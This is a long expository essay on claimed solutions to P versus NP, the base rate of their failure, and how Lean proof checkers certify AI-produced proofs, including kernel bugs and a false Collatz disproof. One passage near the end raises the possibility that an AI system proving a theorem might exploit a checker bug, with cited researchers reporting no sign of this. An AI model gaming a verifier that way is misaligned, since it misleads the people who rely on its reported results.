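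## The record of claimed solutions to P versus NP

Many people have announced a solution to P versus NP, but nobody has confirmed one. The best record of their claims is *The P-versus-NP page*, a list that the computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept on his website. It has 116 entries from 1986 to September 2016. By Woeginger's labels, 61 claim that P = NP and 49 that P ≠ NP. Three claim that some answer is unprovable, one claims both answers under different axioms, and two have no label. Whichever answer is right, at least 49 of the entries reach a false conclusion.

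Most claims go against the view of most experts, probably because an algorithm is easier to write down than an argument about all possible algorithms.

Readers sent Woeginger links to papers, and he summarised what each author claimed to have proved. He did not referee the papers. About twenty entries also mention a refutation, a critical response or the author's retreat from the claim. One author changed "algorithm" to "heuristic" in his title ten days after posting the paper. Most of the other entries give no sign that anyone checked the proof.

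Not every entry is a separate claim. Entry 41 combines two papers by different authors. One claims that the graph isomorphism problem is very hard and the other that it is easy, and according to the entry, together they would imply P = NP. Entry 52 is an April Fools' joke. Several authors appear more than once, and one claimed P ≠ NP in 2010 and 2012, P = NP in June 2015, and P ≠ NP again in February 2016.

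### A base rate from zero successes

A *base rate* is the share of past claims of a given kind that turned out to be correct. For claimed solutions to P versus NP, the observed share is zero, but two standard calculations still give the next claim a small positive probability of being correct.

To apply the *rule of succession*, we assume that each claim has the same unknown probability p of being correct, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After N failures, we weight each value of p by (1 − p)ᴺ, the probability of N failures in a row. The weighted average of p is then 1/(N + 2). With no record, the rule gives ½, which is far too high for a claimed solution to P versus NP, so its other estimates are probably too high as well.

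The other calculation finds the largest p still reasonably compatible with the record. We set the probability of N failures to 5% and solve (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is roughly 3/N. This is the upper 95% confidence limit.

| Number of claims N | What it counts | 1/(N + 2) | 3/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | An illustration, if many entries repeat one another | 1.9% | 6% |
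| 109 | Entries labelled "equal" or "not equal", without the joke | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 116 | All entries | 0.85% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | An illustration, if the list misses most claims | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The last row may be closer to the truth, because Woeginger's list misses many claims. It stopped in 2016, and Woeginger died in 2022, according to MDWiki's *Gerhard J. Woeginger*. It also leaves out most claims that authors send privately to experts. In Computational Complexity's *P v NP Papers Galore* (2025), Fortnow writes that he usually receives about one a month but had received seven in the previous two weeks. Aaronson wrote in August 2025 that such papers used to arrive every week and now, "in the ChatGPT era", arrive every day. At one a day, a single expert would receive a thousand in less than three years.

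The list also can't include attempts that their authors abandoned after finding the mistake themselves. Competent researchers probably do this often, so the record overrepresents people who don't find their own mistakes.

An unconfirmed proof may still be correct. Lipton's *In praise of pnp proofs* (2014) gives the example of Kurt Heegner, a radio engineer who published a proof of a famous theorem in number theory in 1952. Few people believed the proof. In 1969 Harold Stark proved the theorem, went back to Heegner's paper, and found essentially the same proof, with minor errors that were easy to fix. An ignored paper on Woeginger's list could in principle be a similar case, though nobody has found one.

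The record's biggest limitation is that it can contain only failures while the problem is open, because the first confirmed solution would close it. The Riemann hypothesis had such a record too, until November 2026. The base rate is therefore useful for judging an ordinary claim when we know nothing else about it, but we can't use it to estimate how close the real solution is. It also averages over very different papers, and even among the best-known failures, some were much more serious attempts than others.

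### Swart and the travelling salesman

The list begins with Ted Swart of the University of Guelph, who claimed in 1986 and 1987 to have proved P = NP with linear programming. A *linear program* is the problem of finding the best value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and it can be solved in polynomial time. Swart wrote linear programs of polynomial size for the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a network has a round trip that visits every point once. That problem is NP-complete, so a correct linear program of that size would have proved P = NP.

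We can see why the idea is attractive by looking at the travelling salesman problem. We describe a tour by giving each pair of cities the number 1 if the tour goes directly between them and 0 otherwise. Each tour is then a point in a space with one dimension per pair. The tours are the corners of a many-sided solid, the *travelling salesman polytope*, and the shortest tour is the corner where a linear expression, the total distance, is smallest. Describing the solid directly takes an enormous number of inequalities, but extra variables can sometimes shorten such a description dramatically. For example, the region

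|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ| ≤ 1

needs one inequality for each choice of plus and minus signs, or 2ⁿ in total. If we add variables y₁ to yₙ, we can describe it by −yᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ yᵢ for each i and y₁ + … + yₙ ≤ 1. For n = 100, this reduces about 10³⁰ inequalities to 201.

Checking a proposed linear program for the travelling salesman is tedious, and an author can answer each objection with a new version. In 1988 Mihalis Yannakakis ended the discussion by proving that every *symmetric* linear program for the travelling salesman polytope has exponential size. A program is symmetric if renaming the cities changes nothing except the names of the extra variables. Swart's programs were symmetric and had polynomial size, so they must have described the wrong polytope, either by leaving out a tour or by admitting points that are not weighted averages of tours.

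Yannakakis's theorem left asymmetric linear programs open, and in 2010 Sergey Gubin claimed to have found an asymmetric program of polynomial size. Romeo Rizzi published a refutation in January 2011. A year later, Samuel Fiorini and colleagues removed the symmetry condition from the theorem, proving that no linear program of polynomial size describes the travelling salesman polytope, even with extra variables. Their result also refuted Moustapha Diaby, who had been publishing linear programs for the travelling salesman problem and other hard problems since 2004. In 2016, a scientific publisher still brought out a book by Diaby and Mark Karwan that made the same claim.

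Neither theorem proves P ≠ NP, since a fast algorithm doesn't have to work by describing this polytope. But both are real results that came out of a false claim, which is rare. In the Computational Complexity post *Has anything interesting ever come out of a claimed proof that P=NP* (2015), the blog's author recalls hoping that a wrong proof of P = NP might at least contain ideas for speeding up known algorithms. Ten years later, Fortnow wrote that the papers he receives "rarely (really never)" offer new insights.

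### Deolalikar and the public review

The most widely read claim came from Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, in August 2010. His 66-page first version argued that P ≠ NP using ideas from statistical physics and logic. Physicists had found that when a random k-SAT formula (one with k literals in each clause) has almost too many clauses to satisfy, its solutions can fall into many separate clusters. Deolalikar argued that problems in P can't have solution spaces this complicated.

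Experts, including Fields Medalists, examined the paper publicly on the blog Richard Lipton runs with Kenneth Regan. Within days they had raised two objections that invalidated its proof. Ryan Williams pointed out that the shape of the solution space can't separate k-SAT from much easier problems. XOR-SAT, for example, is easy even though its solutions can also be far apart.

Neil Immerman found a different flaw, in the part of the paper that used *descriptive complexity*, the logical approach behind Fagin's theorem. A similar theorem describes P using first-order logic with an extra operator for repeated definitions, but it requires the input's elements to have an order. Without the order, this logic can't express whether a set has an even number of elements, which a program can determine by counting. With the order, every element is related to every other, so arguments that look only at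 an element's immediate neighbourhood are of little use. It is easy to use a theorem that requires the order in one step and an argument that works only without it in another. Aaronson had guessed that the mistake would be in this part because the paper relied heavily on descriptive complexity, and he was almost embarrassed by how little he had needed to understand to make the guess.

Aaronson had also offered to add $200,000 to the prize if the proof turned out to be right. He later apologised for making a bet instead of giving his reasons. He thought most complexity theorists had reached the same conclusion just as quickly but were too cautious to say so in public.

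Deolalikar did not withdraw the claim. A year later, Lipton (2011), in *Deolalikar's Claim*, reported that Deolalikar still believed he had a proof and said that a journal was refereeing an expanded version, which he would not make public. Lipton was impressed by how quickly the online crowd had understood the paper. Aaronson was grateful for the heroic effort but pointed out that it would not scale if claims of this quality arrived several times a year.

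### Blum and the Tardos function

Norbert Blum of the University of Bonn was a more plausible author, having proved in 1984 that a certain function needs about 3n gates. That remained the best lower bound of its kind for general circuits for three decades. In August 2017 he posted a 38-page paper claiming an exponential lower bound. According to *On the edge of eclipses and pnp* (2017), the paper claimed that any circuit for finding a clique of size N^(1/3) in a graph with N edges needs at least 2^Ω(N^(1/6)) gates. The post added that even a superlinear bound for one of Blum's functions would have been exciting.

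Blum started from the method behind Razborov's 1985 theorem on Clique and *monotone* circuits, which have no NOT gates. Christer Berg and Staffan Ulfberg had simplified and improved that method in 1999. Blum claimed that whenever their version gives a lower bound for monotone circuits, the same bound holds for circuits with NOT gates.

That general claim was the paper's weak point, because the method also gives an exponential bound for a function that Éva Tardos described in 1988. Her function is computable in polynomial time, so it has polynomial-size circuits with NOT gates, which Blum's claim would rule out.

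The method can't distinguish the Tardos function from Clique because the two give the same answers on all the graphs it uses. The Tardos function relies on a number, introduced by László Lovász, that we can compute in polynomial time for any graph. This number is at least the size of the largest clique and at most the number of colours needed to give neighbours different colours. A ring of five people, for instance, has a largest clique of two and needs three colours, and its Lovász number is √5, or about 2.24. The Tardos function essentially answers yes if this number is at least k, so it must answer yes for every graph with a clique of size k and no for every graph that we can colour with k − 1 colours. The monotone lower bound for Clique uses only these two kinds of graph. On other graphs the Tardos function may differ from Clique, which is why it can be easy to compute even if Clique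 is hard.

This objection showed that the paper was wrong before anyone had found the faulty step. Blum withdrew the paper later that month and acknowledged that the proof was wrong. In *HTTPS / Kurtz / eclipse / Charlottesville / Blum / P vs. NP*, Aaronson had asked readers to wait until the end of the week before taking the paper seriously. Others were less careful, and Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man Who Claimed To Solve* quotes a news report of an initially positive reaction from a Stanford mathematician.

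### "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"

Unlike Deolalikar's and Blum's papers, "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search" by Ke Xu and Guangyan Zhou passed peer review. *Frontiers of Computer Science*, a Springer journal, accepted it in 2025. Its main theorem concerns *constraint satisfaction problems*, in which each of n variables takes one of d values and each constraint restricts a few of the variables. According to the theorem, for every constant c < 1, solving a certain family of these problems takes more than d^(cn) steps. No algorithm could then do much better than trying all dⁿ assignments, which would be a much stronger result than P ≠ NP.

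The proof in "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search" assumes that every SAT algorithm works by dividing the problem into smaller subproblems, for example by fixing the value of one variable at a time. The complexity theorists Allender and Williams (2025) call this assumption unwarranted in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*. It rules out, without proof, unknown algorithms that work differently, and those are the ones that make P versus NP difficult.

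A known algorithm also contradicts the theorem. According to the paper, its bound holds even if each constraint involves at most two variables, but more than twenty years earlier Williams had found an algorithm that solves that case in about d^(0.8n) steps. It divides the variables into three equal groups and creates a vertex for every assignment to a group that satisfies the constraints within it. It then connects two vertices from different groups if their assignments together satisfy all constraints between those groups. Since no constraint involves three variables, the triangles in this graph are exactly the full solutions, and fast matrix multiplication finds triangles quickly. For 30 variables with ten possible values each, exhaustive search tries 10³⁰ assignments, but this method takes about 10²⁴ steps.

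According to Allender (2025), in *Some thoughts on journals, refereeing, and the P vs NP problem*, Xu and Zhou replied in part that Williams's algorithm needs exponential memory and that researchers exclude such algorithms when they discuss exact methods for constraint satisfaction. They are right about the memory, since the method needs tables with 10²⁰ entries in the example. But the theorem doesn't mention memory, and Williams's paper has more than 500 citations. Restricting the theorem to algorithms with polynomial memory wouldn't fix the proof, which would still depend on the same assumption. The restricted theorem would also still imply P ≠ NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm can use only polynomial memory.

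Allender compares the assumption to a mistake someone could have made about linear programming in the 1970s. At the time, practitioners used variants of the simplex method, none of which was known to run in polynomial time. A proof that covered only those variants would have missed Leonid Khachiyan's polynomial-time algorithm, which works differently.

One of the paper's authors was a deputy editor-in-chief of the journal that published it. The complexity experts on the board whom Allender knew personally told him they had not known about the paper. Its appendix contained praise from researchers, and its text quoted the mathematician Gregory Chaitin as calling the work "truly revolutionary". Chaitin told Allender that he hadn't read it and that the authors had quoted him out of context. The editor-in-chief declined to retract the paper because he saw no evidence of misconduct. The journal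 published the critical comment in September 2025 but left out a closing paragraph that called for an investigation.

Peer review had failed in this way before. Many entries on Woeginger's list appeared in journals or conference proceedings, including some from Springer and the engineering association IEEE. Woeginger noted that Yannakakis's paper was the only one on his page that had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, survived thorough checking by experts and gained general acceptance.

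Xu and Zhou also co-wrote a 2023 study that used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to argue that P ≠ NP. Slashdot's *Can Generative AI Solve Computer Science's Greatest Unsolved Problem?* quotes a report that the researchers gave the model a series of expert roles and guided it through a dialogue towards a proof by contradiction. Because they had chosen the conclusion before the dialogue began, the model's agreement was not independent support for their argument.

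### The "quantale weakness" preprint

A more recent claim comes from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher known for his work on artificial general intelligence. He posted it in October 2025, and a feed entry dates the second version to 24 April 2026. That version has a new title, *A Quantale-Weakness Route to P ≠ NP via CD Evidence Normalization* (2025), and includes a plan to formalise the argument in Lean. In the abstract, Goertzel describes a "proof architecture" but still concludes that P ≠ NP, and he doesn't credit any of the argument to an AI system.

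The argument uses satisfiable formulas in which every satisfying assignment encodes the same hidden message. If P = NP, a short, fast program can find a satisfying assignment for any of these formulas and read off the message, so the message has a very short description given the formula. Goertzel then argues that fast programs can extract almost no information about the message from the formula, so the description must be long, which is a contradiction.

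The first half of the argument is standard. The difficulty is in the second half, where a "normalization theorem" sorts all the relevant information a program can learn from the formula into two kinds of observation and limits how much the program can learn from each. This classification is valid only if it covers programs that don't process evidence in any recognisable way, such as those that perform Gaussian elimination or compute eigenvalues. Xu and Zhou's proof failed at a similar step, so this is a good place to start checking.

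The claim that fast programs fail on most of these formulas, not just some, is also stronger than it needs to be. Aaronson made the same complaint about Deolalikar's attempted proof, since proving that random k-SAT is hard looks much more difficult than proving P ≠ NP.

No expert has confirmed the claimed solution. Eight months after its first version appeared, Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* that the field didn't even have a viable approach to the question.

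### How experts decide what to read

Most experts no longer try to find the error in each paper. In *On Resolving the P vs NP Problem*, Goldreich refuses to check claims about famous open problems and advises other experts to do the same, unless the author clearly and convincingly indicates why the work succeeds where many others failed. He grants that an outsider might solve the problem, but thinks such a person would also have an insight intriguing enough to persuade experts to read on. Heegner's experience suggests that experts aren't always persuaded quickly. According to Computational Complexity's *Debunking proofs* (2009), Gasarch had also largely stopped checking, partly because authors argue back. He expects a proof of P ≠ NP to begin by explaining how it gets around the known barriers.

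Fortnow sorts the papers he receives into three groups. Some assume that a fast program would have to search through a large space of solutions. Others give an algorithm that works on small examples, and he asks the senders to break an RSA encryption challenge or mine some bitcoin. The rest offer a philosophical or physical reinterpretation of a purely mathematical question.

Asking for a demonstration is a good test because the author has to do the work, but it can't refute every false algorithm. Woeginger's list includes one for 3-SAT that supposedly takes n¹³ steps. With 100 variables, that could mean 10²⁶ steps, or about three billion years at a billion steps a second. The author could fail the test and still insist that the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

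Journals have introduced rules to protect their referees. Three journals of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) allow an author only one submission between them on P versus NP or a related question every 24 months, unless an editor invites another. Resubmissions of rejected papers count toward the limit. Theory of Computing's *P/NP policy* explains that authors had been using its volunteer referees to find errors in their papers, then submitting slightly corrected versions. Mathematical Sciences Publishers' *About submissions dealing with important open problems* requires a letter on university letterhead from a mathematician who has read the paper and certifies that it is correct.

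Journals and online archives still make mistakes about what they post. Slashdot's *The 50-year-old Problem That Eludes Theoretical Computer Science* quotes an account of a purported solution that appeared on an ACM journal's website in July 2021 because of an administrative error. That December, in *Warning*, Goldreich (2021) told readers of an online archive he edits that nobody had adequately checked a report claiming several breakthroughs, and that posting it had been a mistake.

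A limit on submissions per author works against one person who submits the same paper repeatedly, but it is much less effective when AI enables thousands of people to each submit a first paper.

### Which warning signs still work

Aaronson published his eight warning signs after the Deolalikar affair, at a time when a wrong proof usually took its author months to write. Four concern the mathematics, and the other four concern how the author builds or presents the argument. AI has made some of the eight much less useful.

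| Warning sign | Can a fluent but wrong paper avoid it? |
|---|---|
| The author can't explain why the argument fails for easy problems such as 2-SAT | An explanation is cheap to write, so readers have to run the test themselves |
| The argument ignores known fast methods, such as linear programming | It can discuss them, but readers can still test the argument against each one |
| The paper proves no weaker new result on the way | Not easily, because experts can check a weaker result separately |
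| Known lower bounds don't follow as special cases | Not easily, because the derivations should be short |
| The paper lacks lemmas, theorems and proofs | Yes |
| It has no clear overview of how it overcomes the barriers | Yes |
| It depends on subtle points of descriptive complexity | Yes, by using a different field |
| The author dwells on the importance of the achievement | Yes |

In minutes, a model can format a false argument as lemmas, add accurate references and write a modest introduction. In Fortnow's comment section, one claimant described twelve papers and more than 100,000 words on a proof of P ≠ NP that supposedly avoided all three barriers. The central idea was to simulate every polynomial-time program and give the opposite answer, which conflicts with the fixed time limit described in the previous section. Another claimant complained that the text resembled his own, and a reader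 suggested that both had used ChatGPT.

Poor presentation can also lead readers to reject a correct proof. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came without a readable overview, and anyone who rejected it for that reason would have been wrong.

The signs that still help in judging a claimed proof are those that require new mathematics. Lipton (2021) observes in *P vs NP Proof Claims* that false claims are always all or nothing, and never make smaller advances on the problem. A model can't produce a partial result just by writing well, and any it does produce is worth having even if the larger proof fails.

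Fortnow suggested in 2025 that authors ask an AI system for a critical review before writing to him. This is a sensible way to find errors, but a favourable review is weak evidence that a proof is correct. The claimant with the twelve papers reported that ChatGPT had found no logical errors in them. Another reader asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model of the time, for a lower bound on circuits that check for any of m possible cliques. The model's argument was that checking m cliques takes about m times as many gates as checking one, which assumes that a circuit can't share work between them. Its answer did include the caveat that the argument was weaker when the cliques overlap heavily, as they do in the full Clique problem. Human authors have made this mistake for decades, and a model that also makes it may miss it when reviewing a proof. Current models are much stronger, but an author can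 still ask for reviews until one is favourable.

Even computer verification is easy to imitate. The same claimant said he had checked his proof in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. A reader opened the main file and found a theorem called "P_not_equal_NP". Its formal statement was just "True", which Coq accepts without any argument about P or NP.

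## What a computer proof checker certifies

A proof checker can accept a file that doesn't prove what its author says it proves, as happened with the Coq theorem whose formal statement was only "True". Most formal proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 use Lean, a proof checker that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), Lean's library, Mathlib, now contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, and a new proof can use any of them.

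### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Every object in Lean has a *type*. For example, the number 5 has the type of natural numbers. A statement such as 2 = 2 is also a type, and its members are the proofs of that statement. Proving a statement means constructing a member of that type, and a false statement should have no members.

An implication is a type of functions. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. This small theorem says that "p and q" implies "q and p":

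```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line gives the name and the statement. The second line is the proof, an expression that Lean users call a *term*. It takes a proof h of "p and q", extracts its two halves, and joins them in the opposite order.

The *kernel*, the small core program that accepts or rejects proofs, works out the type of this term starting with its innermost parts. Since h is a proof of "p and q", h.right is a proof of q and h.left is a proof of p. And.intro combines two proofs, in the order given, into a proof of both statements, so the result is a proof of "q and p". The whole function therefore has the type p ∧ q → q ∧ p. The kernel checks that this matches the stated type and accepts the theorem. If we had written h.left before h.right, the function would have had the type p ∧ q → p ∧ q, and the kernel would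 have rejected it.

The same method works for much harder statements. A proof of P ≠ NP in Lean would be a function that takes any program M and number k and returns a proof that there is a formula M can't answer correctly within the time limit that k sets. (It is a function in the mathematical sense, so a computer need not be able to run it.)

Most people don't write long proofs directly as terms, but as scripts of commands called *tactics*, such as "simplify this expression", or they have an AI system write the scripts. Other parts of Lean translate each script into a term, and the kernel checks the term. A faulty tactic may produce a bad term, but the kernel should reject it.

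### Axioms and unfinished steps

Most proofs in Mathlib rest on three axioms in addition to the rules of Lean's logic.

- *Propositional extensionality* (propext): two statements that imply each other are equal.
- *Choice* (Classical.choice): we can pick a member of any type that has one, even without a rule for picking it. In Lean, this axiom also helps to prove that every statement is either true or false.
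- *Soundness of quotients* (Quot.sound): if we decide to treat related objects as the same, they become equal. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, 1 and 13 become the same hour.

An author can also declare new axioms, including the theorem itself. Lean would then accept a one-line "proof" of P ≠ NP. The placeholder "sorry" similarly lets an author skip a proof. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, uses it to close the goal 2 = 2 and notes that it closes any other goal too. The command "#print axioms" reveals both by listing every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used deep in the library. An unfinished step appears in the list as an axiom of its own. Readers should question any axiom besides the standard three.

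The axioms a proof uses can change from one version of Lean to another. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line theorem that uses two of the standard axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and all three under 4.36.0, because the newer version used a different library proof of a routine fact about numbers. The theorem's meaning didn't change, but a report of a successful check should name the exact version because of differences like this.

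### What the check depends on

The kernel is a program running on ordinary hardware, so a bug or hardware fault can cause it to accept an invalid proof. There is a standard safeguard against each possible failure.

| What could fail | Routine control |
|---|---|
| The proof has an unfinished step or an added axiom | List the axioms behind the final theorem |
| Someone has altered the library, or the code works only on the author's machine | Rebuild everything with a fixed version and compare the library files with the official ones |
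| The kernel has a bug | Check the proof with kernels that other people wrote |
| The compiler or the hardware introduces an error | Use checkers in different programming languages, on different machines |
| The definitions in the statement are wrong | Have experts read them |

No program can carry out the last control alone, because a kernel cannot access what the author meant. The other controls are mostly mechanical, though they can require a lot of computing power. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

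Buzzard also ran the code in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment, because compiling a Lean file can run programs written in it, which could in theory delete his files. A more thorough precaution is to export the finished proof as plain data. The export contains the definitions, statements and proof terms but no instructions to run, so separate checkers can read it without running any code hidden in the source.

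### The Riemann hypothesis proof

Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the largest public test of these controls. It has roughly 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, only two of those files contain the whole claim. One defines four propositions, and the other proves them and Mathlib's own version of the hypothesis by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 files.

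On the day of the release, Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the checks he ran with Claude Code. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that every file compiled without errors under Lean 4.33.1 and that the five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. All 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had altered the library to help the proof. He then ran four kernels.

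| Kernel | Main author | Result by the evening of 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Lean's developers | Accepted all 175,187 compiled files |
| nanoda | Chris Bailey | Accepted the full export in about 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Mario Carneiro | Accepted all compiled files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche | Claude, supervised by Joachim Breitner | Accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in the export in just over three minutes |

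That evening, the official kernel, which uses only one processor core at a time, was still checking the exported version. Older copies of con-leche and its sister program con-ron had stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. They had found no wrong step before stopping.

A separate check confirmed that the final theorem was the intended one. Volunteers wrote a short "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the Riemann hypothesis without proving it. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. The statement's wording predates the proof, since Loeffler and Stoll had already described how they added the hypothesis to Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

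By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file, so a hardware error or a tampered machine is very unlikely to explain the result. The official kernel and con-ron also accepted the exported version, as did several other checkers written in different programming languages. The Lean and Mathlib communities then declared "full confidence" in the proof.

These checks were not completely independent. Carneiro's lean4lean copies part of its method from the official kernel, so a bug in that part could affect both. Claude helped to find the Riemann proof, wrote con-leche and ran Sutherland's checks. But con-leche is a fixed program that anyone can inspect and run, so its result does not depend on Claude's judgement. Nanoda, a separate program with a human author, gave the same result.

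The checks did not explain the mathematics. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) points out that Alpöge had published only a four-page note with the code. Five days after the release, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) listed a definitive exposition for mathematicians and recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute as still to come.

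### Faults in proof checkers

Four months before the Riemann proof, Lean's official kernel had accepted a false disproof of the *Collatz conjecture*. The conjecture says that if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, we eventually reach 1. Ramana Kumar published the Lean "disproof", produced with the help of AI, on 25 July 2026. It contained no "sorry".

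Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of *False*, which should have no proof. Anything follows from False, so the trick didn't depend on Collatz and could also have "proved" P = NP, P ≠ NP or both.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to *inductive types*, which build objects from simpler ones, as lists are built from their elements. When one such type appeared inside another, the kernel sometimes discarded part of the definition before checking it, so an invalid expression in that part could go undetected. Lean's usual input process would have caught the invalid expression, but the disproof's definition went directly to the kernel. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. The mistake was in the program, not in the logic it implements.

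A week-old version of nanoda, Bailey's independent checker, also accepted the false proof. Nanoda did check the part that the official kernel skipped, but it had a different bug, and the disproof used an expression that both checkers wrongly accepted. The nanoda bug had been fixed a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Independent checkers are therefore much less useful if people run old versions of them.

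Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He blames the size of Lean's kernel, which includes complicated features such as inductive types. Systems such as HOL Light derive these features from a few basic rules, so a mistake in the derivation can't create a contradiction. Paulson acknowledges that researchers have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

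Two days later, de Moura reported some evidence for independent checkers. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. This shows that the two programs often fail in different places, but it doesn't fully answer Paulson, because the search was deliberate and nobody had relied on the false proofs.

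Errors can also come from outside the kernel. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean displaying the usual signs of a successful check for a proof that is far too short. The cause was a bug in a function that extracts part of a text, which failed at extremely large positions. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version that Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. But nanoda is a Rust program that doesn't use Lean's text functions, and Sutherland's instructions build con-leche with version 4.36.0, which includes the fix.

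#### Checkers with proofs of their own

The developers responded to the bugs by building *verified* checkers, which come with a proof that they never accept a false theorem. De Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that the proof for one of these checkers, con-leche, gives everything the program accepts an interpretation in ordinary set theory. If set theory is consistent, con-leche's method can't accept a proof of False. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker and addresses doubts about Lean's logic.

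It doesn't rule out a bug in the Lean compiler, which turns con-leche into a running program. To guard against that, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. The translation, con-ron, comes with a proof that it follows con-leche's method.

This is circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable. A kernel bug could in principle have let a false proof of reliability through. But for a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis to pass, con-leche would also have to contain a real mistake, the Riemann proof would have to exploit it, and nanoda would have to miss the same invalid step.

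AI systems have made checker bugs much easier to find, and they might exploit one instead of proving the theorem they were given. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he hasn't seen an AI agent try this without explicit instructions. On the day of Alpöge's release, Aaronson thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly do it, but he saw no sign that one had. He also noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate. The Collatz disproof passed two checkers, but it was never accepted as a theorem.

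Size may become a harder problem than bugs. One Lean proof already exceeds 50 million lines, and some users propose libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says the current method of external checking can't handle libraries that large. Fortnow suspects in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that proofs in complexity theory grow especially long when formalised. If so, a formal proof of P ≠ NP might pass Lean's own kernel but be too large for independent kernels to check.

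### Objections to relying on Lean

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects to how AI companies present their Lean results. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. The proof's Lean code came out later, and Woit titled his post on that release *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026). The delay was a fair reason for suspicion, but only until anyone with a large enough computer could repeat the check.

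Gasarch counts Woit as a "Lean-skeptic" in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). Gasarch himself thinks bugs in Lean aren't the real issue and people should worry more about whether the theorem has been translated into Lean correctly. He expects mathematicians to fix some bugs in Lean, get better at translating theorems, and eventually read and repair the proofs themselves. He concedes that Lean earned its good track record before AI systems produced proofs on this scale. His answer is convincing for a proof that several current checkers have accepted, but less so for one that has passed only the official kernel. After the Collatz episode, a bug is a realistic explanation for a surprising result that only one program has checked.

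Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, raises a more philosophical objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He says he believes theorems verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he doesn't know they are true until he has studied the proofs himself. He is right that most people who rely on Lean have never read its kernel. But they also rely on others when they cite a theorem from a journal, and a referee's private judgement is much harder to repeat than a computation. Anyone with a fast machine and about 50 gigabytes of memory can check the Riemann export with con-leche in a few minutes.

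### Comparison with refereeing

Nobody knows how often refereed mathematics papers contain serious errors, because journals don't recheck a random sample of what they publish. Some errors go unnoticed for years, as in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, where Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later. "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search" is a more recent paper with an error that peer review missed.

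Referees may also be unable to check a proof completely. When Thomas Hales submitted his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which relied on long computer calculations, a panel of twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to formalise the proof, which took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's system generated its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The work needed to formalise a proof was once a good reason to rely on referees alone, but it is now a much weaker one.

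Buzzard reports that about 45% of OpenAI's 722 October papers came with some Lean code, and that OpenAI has retracted three of the others because of a sign error. That is three retractions among roughly 400 papers without Lean code and none among roughly 300 with it. But if both groups had the same retraction rate, the chance of seeing no retractions among the papers with Lean code would be about one in ten. The three retractions may also share a single cause, and Buzzard notes that for many of the papers nobody has yet run all the tests he recommends. These counts are therefore only weak evidence that Lean prevents errors. The stronger reason to expect fewer errors is that Lean's kernel checks every inference, while a referee has to skip most of them.

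Better figures may come from mathematicians who formalise their own papers. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to do this. If many authors formalised their published work and reported what they found, we could estimate the error rate of refereeing directly.

### What an accepted proof establishes

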